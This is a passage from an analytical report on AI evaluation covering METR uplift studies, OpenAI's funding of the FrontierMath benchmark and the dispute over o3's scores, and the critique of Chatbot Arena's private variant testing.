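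Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed sent a response. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

Records of actual work are harder to exaggerate. METR (2026) examined transcripts of seven technical staff members using Anthropic's agent Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that it sped up the tasks it assisted with by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, since people who finish some tasks ten times as fast probably do not produce ten times as much value.

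The most recent trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dropped the condition that developers disliked, working without AI. In this pilot, published on 30 November, everyone was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for *fine-tuning*, or further training, a model. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

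With this design, METR can keep enthusiastic AI users in the sample and stop participants from holding back tasks. But METR chooses a single task, as the vendor did in its 2022 trial, so the factor of 1.8 may not hold for other work. And because every participant used AI, the pilot can't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

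## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for and owned by a company it tests

METR accepted free usage from AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks progress in AI, depended far more heavily on one company for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and owns its 300 core problems. In December 2024, a month after the launch, the company announced a record score on the benchmark, and the public learned of OpenAI's involvement the same day.

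### Hard problems with checkable answers

Epoch wanted problems that would test the limits of the best models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them. The original 300, called Tiers 1 to 3, range from undergraduate level to problems for an advanced graduate student. Epoch later added 50 research-level problems as Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2% on FrontierMath, so nearly the whole scale remained for measuring progress.

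Epoch kept nearly all the problems unpublished to limit contamination. Contamination can still occur through people who have the file and through records of earlier tests, because a developer's computers usually receive every question an evaluator asks its model.

The model can run Python while it works, and it finishes by submitting a short program that returns the answer, typically a large integer or a complicated exact expression, so grading needs no judge. A guess will almost never be right. But the grader checks only the answer, so a model can score without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

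### What OpenAI bought

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025:

- OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
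- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to make its involvement public.

Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave it shortly before presenting its model o3 on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch then added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote did not mention that OpenAI had the solutions. This became public in January, after one of Epoch's contractors complained online that the mathematicians had not known whom they were working for.

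The contract better explains why Epoch kept quiet in public than why it didn't tell many of the mathematicians. Epoch says it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, without naming the company, but never told many others. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness.

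Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the material, but only verbally, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. A written promise would have been nearly as hard for outsiders to check, though breaking it would have carried more legal risk. A larger problem is that the promise covered only training. A company that has the problems can test every experimental version of a model on them and keep whatever changes raise the score, just as the insurer could tune its instructions on its 200 test letters. OpenAI denied using the data to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself.

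### 25% in December, 10% in April

OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, against a previous best of 2%. Epoch tested the released model and published its result on 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch 290, so the standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or 3.7 points. The gap is four times that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let the model compute for longer, or the different sets of problems may have affected the scores.

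The change of problems is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Suppose that all 180 of OpenAI's problems were among Epoch's 290, and that o3 solved 25.2% of those and none of the other 110. Its score on the full set would then be

0.252 × 180 / 290 ≈ 15.6%

Even this extreme case leaves more than 5 points unexplained, so the subset can be only part of the answer.

More computing is a likelier cause. According to Glazer, OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. OpenAI's promotional chart showed 25.2%. Epoch did not know what the higher figures meant. Glazer guessed that they came from some mixture of extreme computing, tools, surrounding software and taking the majority answer from many tries, and was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model. For o3-mini, *Don’t over-update on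 FrontierMath results* cites an OpenAI figure of 32% with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. For both models, Epoch's result was close to the lower of OpenAI's two scores.

A later experiment shows how much extra attempts can raise a model's score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the same 290 problems. The table gives the share of problems the model solved at least once.

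| Tries per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 tries succeeds adds 16 to 22 points, more than the whole gap for o3. This does not show that OpenAI counted that way, but it means a FrontierMath score is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of tries. The score for one try is the relevant one for someone who needs an answer and has no key to check it against.

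The public o3 was also a different model from the prerelease version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested that version on its own benchmark. The foundation said the public model was tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

The two scores could differ for any of these reasons without anyone having made an error. A developer may reasonably want to know what its model can do with extra computing and better software, and a different set of problems can produce a different score. The two figures were also for different versions of the model, and only Epoch's was for the version customers could use. OpenAI was at fault for advertising the higher score without saying how it had obtained it, and for a version it did not go on to sell.

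Epoch has made errors in its own runs. In the 32-run experiment, a bug made it run GPT-5 at medium effort instead of high. When it tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed connections affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch generally marked such problems as wrong. It published these details with the scores. Mistakes of this kind mostly lower a model's score, so developers who complain that an outsider has underestimated their model will sometimes be right.

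### Problems OpenAI could not prepare for

Glazer had promised a stricter test of o3, on holdout problems that OpenAI had not seen before, and said it would be "airtight". Days later, Epoch explained that OpenAI would receive the statements of the holdout problems but not the solutions. The April figure did not come from the promised test either, because it covered the whole private set.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that such a holdout was an illusion. If Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same, or buy the solutions from the people who wrote them, while its rivals would not even see the problem statements. Romer also rejected Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results, because in a market that one firm may come to dominate, a false claim only has to go undetected until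 the firm's lead is secure.

Romer is right that OpenAI could easily afford to pay for 50 solutions, even if each problem took several days. Withholding solutions protects against memorised answers and careless leaks, but not against a company that deliberately prepares for the test. Romer was wrong to predict that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. The contract allowed Epoch to publish results for any model, and within three months it published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's.

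Epoch has since strengthened the holdout for the hardest problems. OpenAI can see all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch has published this comparison for two OpenAI models, the first in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

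| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received, whereas cheating would have produced the opposite result. Epoch concluded from the first row that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That description is fair, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because both Tier 4 rows use the same 48 problems and the 20 held-out ones may be easier for models.

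The last row points the other way, by 10 points. Its standard error is

√(52 × 48 / 237 + 42 × 58 / 53) ≈ 7.5 points

so the 95% interval for OpenAI's advantage runs from about −5 to +25 points. The result is compatible with no advantage at all and with a large one. Epoch could get a sharper answer by running models from Anthropic and Google on the same two groups. Their developers have neither set of solutions, so the gap in their scores would show how much the groups differ in difficulty, and any further gap for OpenAI's models would need another explanation.

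### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in the problems probably affected scores more than OpenAI's access did. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty because of ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, having repaired 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

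Scores rose for every model, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October 2025, Epoch had allowed for an error rate of 10% and estimated that another 20% of the problems were beyond the models of the time. Some of that 20% probably had wrong answer keys, so a right answer would have been marked wrong. Wrong answer keys are common in benchmarks, but few benchmarks have had more expert attention than this one.

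OpenAI also paid for work on this audit. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists it as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. The outcome gives little reason to suspect that OpenAI steered the review towards problems its own models had been marked wrong on, though a sponsor could in principle do so. After the corrections, the top model was Claude Fable 5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4.

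Those scores also make FrontierMath much less useful for ranking the best models. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and a score of 88% means solving 36 of them. At that level, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, or two problems.

### Do developers inflate their scores?

Epoch AI tested whether developers' figures are generally too high, as the o3 episode might suggest. It used GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested and compared its own score for that model with the published one. Seven of the published scores came from the developers themselves. Mistral had not published a figure, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

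| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |

For each model, Epoch divided the gap by its standard error. For GPT-5 the calculation is

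z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

That is far below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least as large as GPT-5's, in either direction, would occur about 59% of the time. None of the gaps was close to significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

The data rule out gross inflation on this test, such as reporting a score of 10 as 25, but smaller exaggerations could have gone undetected. OpenAI could have claimed up to 88.8% for GPT-5, 4.3 points above Epoch's score (1.96 times the standard error of 2.2), without the difference being statistically significant. For the two models with a standard error of 3.2, the margin is more than 6 points, and a smaller exaggeration than that could be enough to put a vendor ahead of a rival in an advertisement.

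The test may also be less sensitive than it needs to be. For a score of 84.5% on 198 questions, Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 2.6 points, so Epoch's standard error of 2.2 seems to reflect mostly uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the set. But OpenAI and Epoch used the same questions, so a paired comparison, like the one for the insurer's letters, would be more sensitive. It would require developers to publish their models' individual answers.

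Six of the seven gaps are positive, and the average is 1.1 points. If each developer's figure were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, the probability of at least six of seven falling above would be (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 8 / 128, or about 6%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles that to 12.5%. Seven cases are too few to tell whether the pattern is due to chance. Fifty developers with the same proportion above would be enough, but they wouldn't reveal the cause, because companies that tune their instructions carefully, or pick the better of two honest runs, would produce the same small surplus as companies that cheat.

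Agreement is also easier to reach on GPQA Diamond because the questions have four options, the format is standard, and tools and large computing budgets matter less. Epoch warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues found far more disagreement in their broader collection. Developers' numbers seem most trustworthy on benchmarks that, unlike FrontierMath, leave them few choices in the setup.

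### How much the money matters

Epoch approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, so FrontierMath might not have existed without a company's money, at least at that size. The payment did not decide what score a model got, but it matters because of what came with it, which had quite different consequences.

Having the solutions gave OpenAI a chance to prepare that its rivals lacked, and the evidence that it gained nothing from this is only moderately good. Having the problems also let OpenAI run the test itself. The 25.2% was OpenAI's own measurement, though the benchmark carried an independent group's name, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the result on the released model until four months later. If Epoch had kept the problems to itself, OpenAI would have needed Epoch to run the test, and Epoch would have known how many tries o3 had.

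The secrecy did separate damage because readers in November 2024 could not allow for a conflict of interest they did not know about, and mathematicians could not make an informed choice about whether to work for OpenAI. Epoch has since added to its FrontierMath results a funding notice and a link to a conflict-of-interest statement. It has also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

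There is little sign that the money influenced what Epoch published. It reported o3's 10% score while it had a continuing relationship with OpenAI. It also accepted payment and computing credits from xAI to evaluate Grok 4, then published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Subtler influence would be harder to see, because OpenAI has hired Epoch repeatedly and an organisation that hopes for another contract may soften an awkward finding or avoid asking a question. Most of Epoch's disclosed money comes from elsewhere, including about $48 million since 2022 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. But its list of funders gives no amounts for OpenAI, so readers cannot calculate how much Epoch depends on OpenAI.

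Epoch arranged its next benchmarks differently. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, launched in July 2026, consists of questions that no mathematician has answered, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. There is no answer key for a sponsor to hold. Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and anyone can buy access to the checking programs. OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI can therefore check as many attempts as it likes in private, but its rivals can buy the same right.

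A second successor uses 68 publicly available open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In its paper, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce AI successes in mathematics but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore fixes the budget at $300 per problem, with one attempt each. A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, but the cost rose from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Epoch published both results and kept 3% as the score.

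## Chatbot Arena: a university leaderboard that became a company

Most requests to chatbots, such as writing a wedding speech, have no answer key like FrontierMath's, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by these preferences. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they announce models. Arena, the company that now runs the site (called LMArena until January 2026), makes its money by selling evaluations to model developers and others.

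### From votes to a rating

A user types any request and receives two answers from models whose names the site hides. The user picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model* instead, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

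P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose users prefer model A to model B in 60 votes out of 100, with no ties. The best fit makes A 1.5 times as strong as B, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60%. The leaderboard shows strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings:

difference in score = 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points

With only 100 votes, the 95% interval for this lead runs from about 3 points to 144.

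If users also prefer B to a third model, C, by 60 to 40, then A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 69% of their battles, even if the two have never been compared. This lets the site rank hundreds of models without trying every pair. But the calculation gives each model a single number for strength, so the score of a model that writes good poems and bad code depends on how many people ask for poems.

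Small leads mean little, because a model 10 points ahead of another should win 51.4% of their battles. Since November 2025, Arena has published the best and worst rank each model could have, given the uncertainty in the scores.

Factors other than quality also influence votes. Arena adjusts statistically for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through, and it found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

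### From student project to $3.1 billion

Two of the company's founders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, were postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley. The third, Ion Stoica, is a professor there and a co-founder of the software company Databricks. The leaderboard began within LMSys, a research collective with several other projects, and moved to its own site in September 2024. The organisers said in LMSys' *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they wanted to give the leaderboard more independence.

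They announced the company in April 2025. LMArena promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any developer, and admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. Investors did not wait for one:

| Date | Round | Raised | Valuation | Leading or named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Seed | $100 million | $600 million | Andreessen Horowitz, UC Investments |
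| January 2026 | Series A | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments |
| October 2026 | Series B | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners, Khosla Ventures |

The figures come from Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The University of California, where the project began, now owns part of the company through UC Investments, which manages the university's money.

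In September 2025, LMArena began selling model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how a model performs with LMArena's users. Annualized sales reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, has said that customers pay for what they use, so this income could shrink faster than subscription income would. The users, who are unpaid, numbered more than 10 million a month in June and had cast 82 million votes, according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*.

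Arena has an obvious conflict of interest because it sells to the developers it ranks. The conflict differs from the one at FrontierMath, where a single developer had paid for the benchmark. Arena's customers compete with one another and watch the rankings closely, and any points given to one would hurt the rest. This protects fairly well against favours to one customer, but not against rules that benefit large developers as a group and hurt smaller ones or readers. In 2025, before the leaderboard had any revenue, critics accused it of having such rules, so a wish to please paying customers can't be the whole explanation.

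### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the battles came from records the leaderboard's organisers had released. The team added about 5,800 battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, the public history of the rankings, and 197,000 prompts the site had sent to models made by Cohere, where most of the authors worked.

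The collected battles included unreleased models that developers were testing under code names. The team asked these models who had made them and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 during the three months. The team found none from universities. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify themselves, but even if a few models were misattributed, Meta would still have had far more variants than most developers.

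A developer could see the scores of its variants and publish only the best. The organisers had always been open about testing unreleased models, and LMSys (2024) set out a policy of sharing such a model's result privately and then removing the model. By April 2025, Arena had run more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 evaluations of public models.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data developers received. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to that model, so it receives more prompts when the model appears in more battles. The highest share of a day's battles for a single model was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Another 41 models,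 whose makers had released more than the weights, had received 8.9%.

Any leaderboard has to drop old models. The organisers officially listed 47 of the 243 models as retired, but the team found that 205, including many not on that list, almost never appeared in battles any more. The team stressed that this happened more often to open models, but the difference was modest. It affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

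Retirement can still distort the scores of the models that remain, because the requests change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, and its old battles continue to affect the scores of the models it faced. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the team retired one model halfway through, and the final order of the others changed. The simulation doesn't measure how often this happened on the real leaderboard.

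### The best of 27 scores

Publishing the best of several private scores is a form of selective reporting, like the withdrawals from Vals AI's legal tests. Its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were equally good and each received 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. The standard error of each variant's win rate would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

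Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on the leaderboard, so the standard error of each score is about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the centre. The published score would therefore be about 22 points too high, even though the variants were equally good. With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the expected error in the published score to about 13.

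Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. The company was right, since the gap was 17 points and its standard error was about 15. But a developer can still exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score.

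The paper's larger numbers are much less reliable. It reports in one place that testing 10 variants raised the best score in its simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. If the scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would have to be about 65 points to produce the first result and 27 to produce the second. LMArena pointed out that the authors had chosen the spread themselves and that it did not describe real Arena scores. The company estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14 for that case, so the two sides' underlying statistics are compatible, and the company's figure is more realistic.

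Real variants are not identical, however, and then part of the gain is genuine. Let σ be the standard error of a score and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths. The observed scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and on average the genuine share of the winner's lead is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With σ at 11 points, the best of 27 variants compares with the average variant as follows:

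| Spread in true strength (τ) | Apparent lead | Genuine part | Due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 11 points | 31 | 16 | 16 |
| 22 points | 49 | 39 | 10 |

The more the variants differ, the more useful the test is for finding the best one, and the less luck adds to its score. This supports the company's argument that private testing helps developers identify their best models. But the company goes too far when it says that any non-trivial boost must come from a substantial improvement in the model, since a lucky 10 or 20 points can move a model up several places. In the team's second experiment, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is slightly more than chance would easily explain. Only Meta and the leaderboard company know the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so nobody else can say how much Meta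 gained.

The effect of luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, 1,000 new votes will halve the excess, and 9,000 new votes will reduce it to about 2. By then, though, the early score will have appeared in the launch announcement and news stories.

Even a genuine rise in an Arena score shows only that a model has become better at winning votes. Meta advertised an Arena score for an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's organisers said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to human preferences. They then added a separate entry for the version that people could download. The score Meta advertised was for a model that customers could not get, as was OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath.

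### Training on voters' questions

To find out how much the data could help a model, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples drawn from Arena battles. Each copy then answered 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test set that the Arena's researchers compiled from users' requests. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size.

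| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, did not improve, and the authors concluded that the model had adapted to the Arena without becoming better in general.

The company replied that the experiment involved no votes and so could not support a claim about Arena scores. ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings across models, but a model trained for one may not improve equally on the other. Some of the gain may also have been an improvement that ordinary users would notice, because a model can learn to write clearer and more helpful replies without gaining the knowledge that MMLU measures. A test on conversations from a different source would have better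 shown whether the gain was specific to the Arena.

Part of the advantage could also come from repeated prompts. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. A developer that had kept December's prompts would have seen some of January's test in advance, a mild form of contamination.

### What Arena changed

The company disputed several claims besides those about the simulation and the training experiment. It said that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as open. The paper's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6%, and the lower number covers only the fully open ones. The company also said it showed the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience.

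LMArena also denied giving large developers special treatment, saying that anyone could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Singh and colleagues believe that only some developers knew this. Both claims could be true, and the company's promise to state the rule explicitly in future suggests that the rule had not been clear before. A later version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes it.

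Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in autumn 2026, meets some of the critics' demands:

| What the critics asked for | Arena's policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No. Developers receive private results and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit. Any developer may test several if there is capacity |
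| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
| List every retired model | Yes |

When Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. The company had first promised this label only for developers that tested more than 10 variants at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if the versions turn out to differ, as they did with Llama 4.

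Arena has not met the most important demand, so a reader who sees a preliminary score cannot tell whether the developer tested one variant or 27. Printing the number of variants beside the score would let readers correct for it themselves without revealing secret designs.

### Critics who compete on the leaderboard

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and enters them on the leaderboard. Another was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that also has models on the leaderboard. The remaining four were at Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo and MIT. The authors disclose Cohere's entries and say they began the project when they noticed that one of the company's models was appearing in few battles. Cohere would benefit if the site showed its models more often or readers trusted its rivals' scores less.

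This is a good reason to check the work, and much of it can be checked without trusting Cohere. The arithmetic of choosing the best score needs no data. Anyone can recalculate the shares of battles and the retirements from public records. The team published the private models' code names and its guesses about who made them, so Meta or Google could correct the list. In its reply, Chatbot Arena did not dispute the count of 27.

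The training experiment is harder for outsiders to check because it used Cohere's own base model and private training data. They also cannot inspect the prompts behind the figures on repetition. The two sides describe Cohere's own private testing differently, and neither has published enough to resolve the difference. The paper reports four variants on the main leaderboard, all tested for the study, while the company says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including models that handle images.

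The paper's weakest number, the simulated gain of 100 points, exaggerates the problem in the direction that suits Cohere. This may be a coincidence, since academics with no commercial interest also like striking results. The company behind Chatbot Arena had a stake too, because the people who replied to the paper were about to raise $100 million on the leaderboard's reputation. As a participant, Cohere could submit identical models and see the traffic they received, an advantage a university investigating the leaderboard would have lacked.

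Scale AI, which competes with Arena for developers' spending on human feedback, launched its own leaderboard in September 2025, which ranks models separately by users' profession, region and age. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) contrasts Scale's contributors with the technology enthusiasts who dominate other platforms. In 2026, Arena announced that it would give academics up to $50,000 per project for research on AI evaluation, including work that examines existing methods. This may produce useful criticism, but some future critics will have received funding from Arena.

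### What votes can tell a buyer

A vote records which of two answers a person preferred after reading them. For some jobs, that is close to what a buyer wants to know. For example, a company choosing a model to write friendly replies to customers should care which replies people prefer, and millions of votes measure this better than a panel of 20 employees could.

Voters often ask questions because they don't know the answers, and in those cases their votes are a poor guide to correctness. Someone who asks a legal question may well prefer a fluent answer that misdescribes a real case, the kind of error that Stanford's graders found only by reading the sources. Arena has acknowledged part of this problem by adding other measures. According to its *Product Changelog*, it began ranking models by factual accuracy in July 2026. A month earlier, it had launched rankings of agents based on their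 behaviour during a task, such as how well they respond to a user's corrections.

The newer measures need the same scrutiny as any benchmark. In September Arena redefined its score for responding to corrections, because the old version gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time. In October it changed how it counted agents' failed commands, and many models moved in the ranking. Arena explained both changes openly, but a buyer who had used those scores to choose an agent in August would have relied on faulty definitions.

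Arena's mix of requests is also a problem for a buyer who needs a model for a specific job. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters at the time, less than the length of many insurance policies.

Suppose 1% of votes concern insurance claims and model B wins 80% of these against model A. If A wins 55.4% of the other votes, it still wins 55% overall and leads B by about 35 points. The insurer from the earlier example would pick the wrong model, even though every vote was honest and the statistics were sound. Arena's separate rankings for coding, documents and other categories reduce this problem, but no category is likely to match one insurer's letters.

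The insurer can still use the method. It could show its own claims handlers two unlabelled explanations of the same decision, written by different models, and ask which one they would rather send to the customer. With 200 votes, the margin of error on the win rate would be about 7 percentage points. Unlike most voters on a public website, the handlers would know the policy and the right decision. No developer would have seen the explanations or chosen which result to publish.

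## Business software: a services company tests models inside its own applications

An insurer that asks its claims handlers to compare two models is testing as a customer. *Integrators*, companies that build software for other businesses, can do the same on a larger scale because they use models in many applications and see where the models fail. EPAM Systems, an American integrator, described its method in October 2026 in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 14 authors, all of whom work for EPAM, tested models inside three complete business applications.

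EPAM developed none of the models, so it is an outsider to OpenAI or Anthropic and has a customer's access to their models. But it built the applications around the models, so when it tests those applications it is testing its own work.

### Three applications and eight steps

The first application translates database code from Oracle, a commercial product, to PostgreSQL, which is free. It splits the code into units such as tables and functions, and sends each one to fixed rules, a cheap model or a stronger model, depending on its difficulty. It then tries the translation in PostgreSQL and sends it back for repair if something fails. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), an earlier description of the same three applications, points out that because this migration agent has no Oracle database to check against, a pass is evidence about PostgreSQL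 only, and the code may still behave differently from the original.

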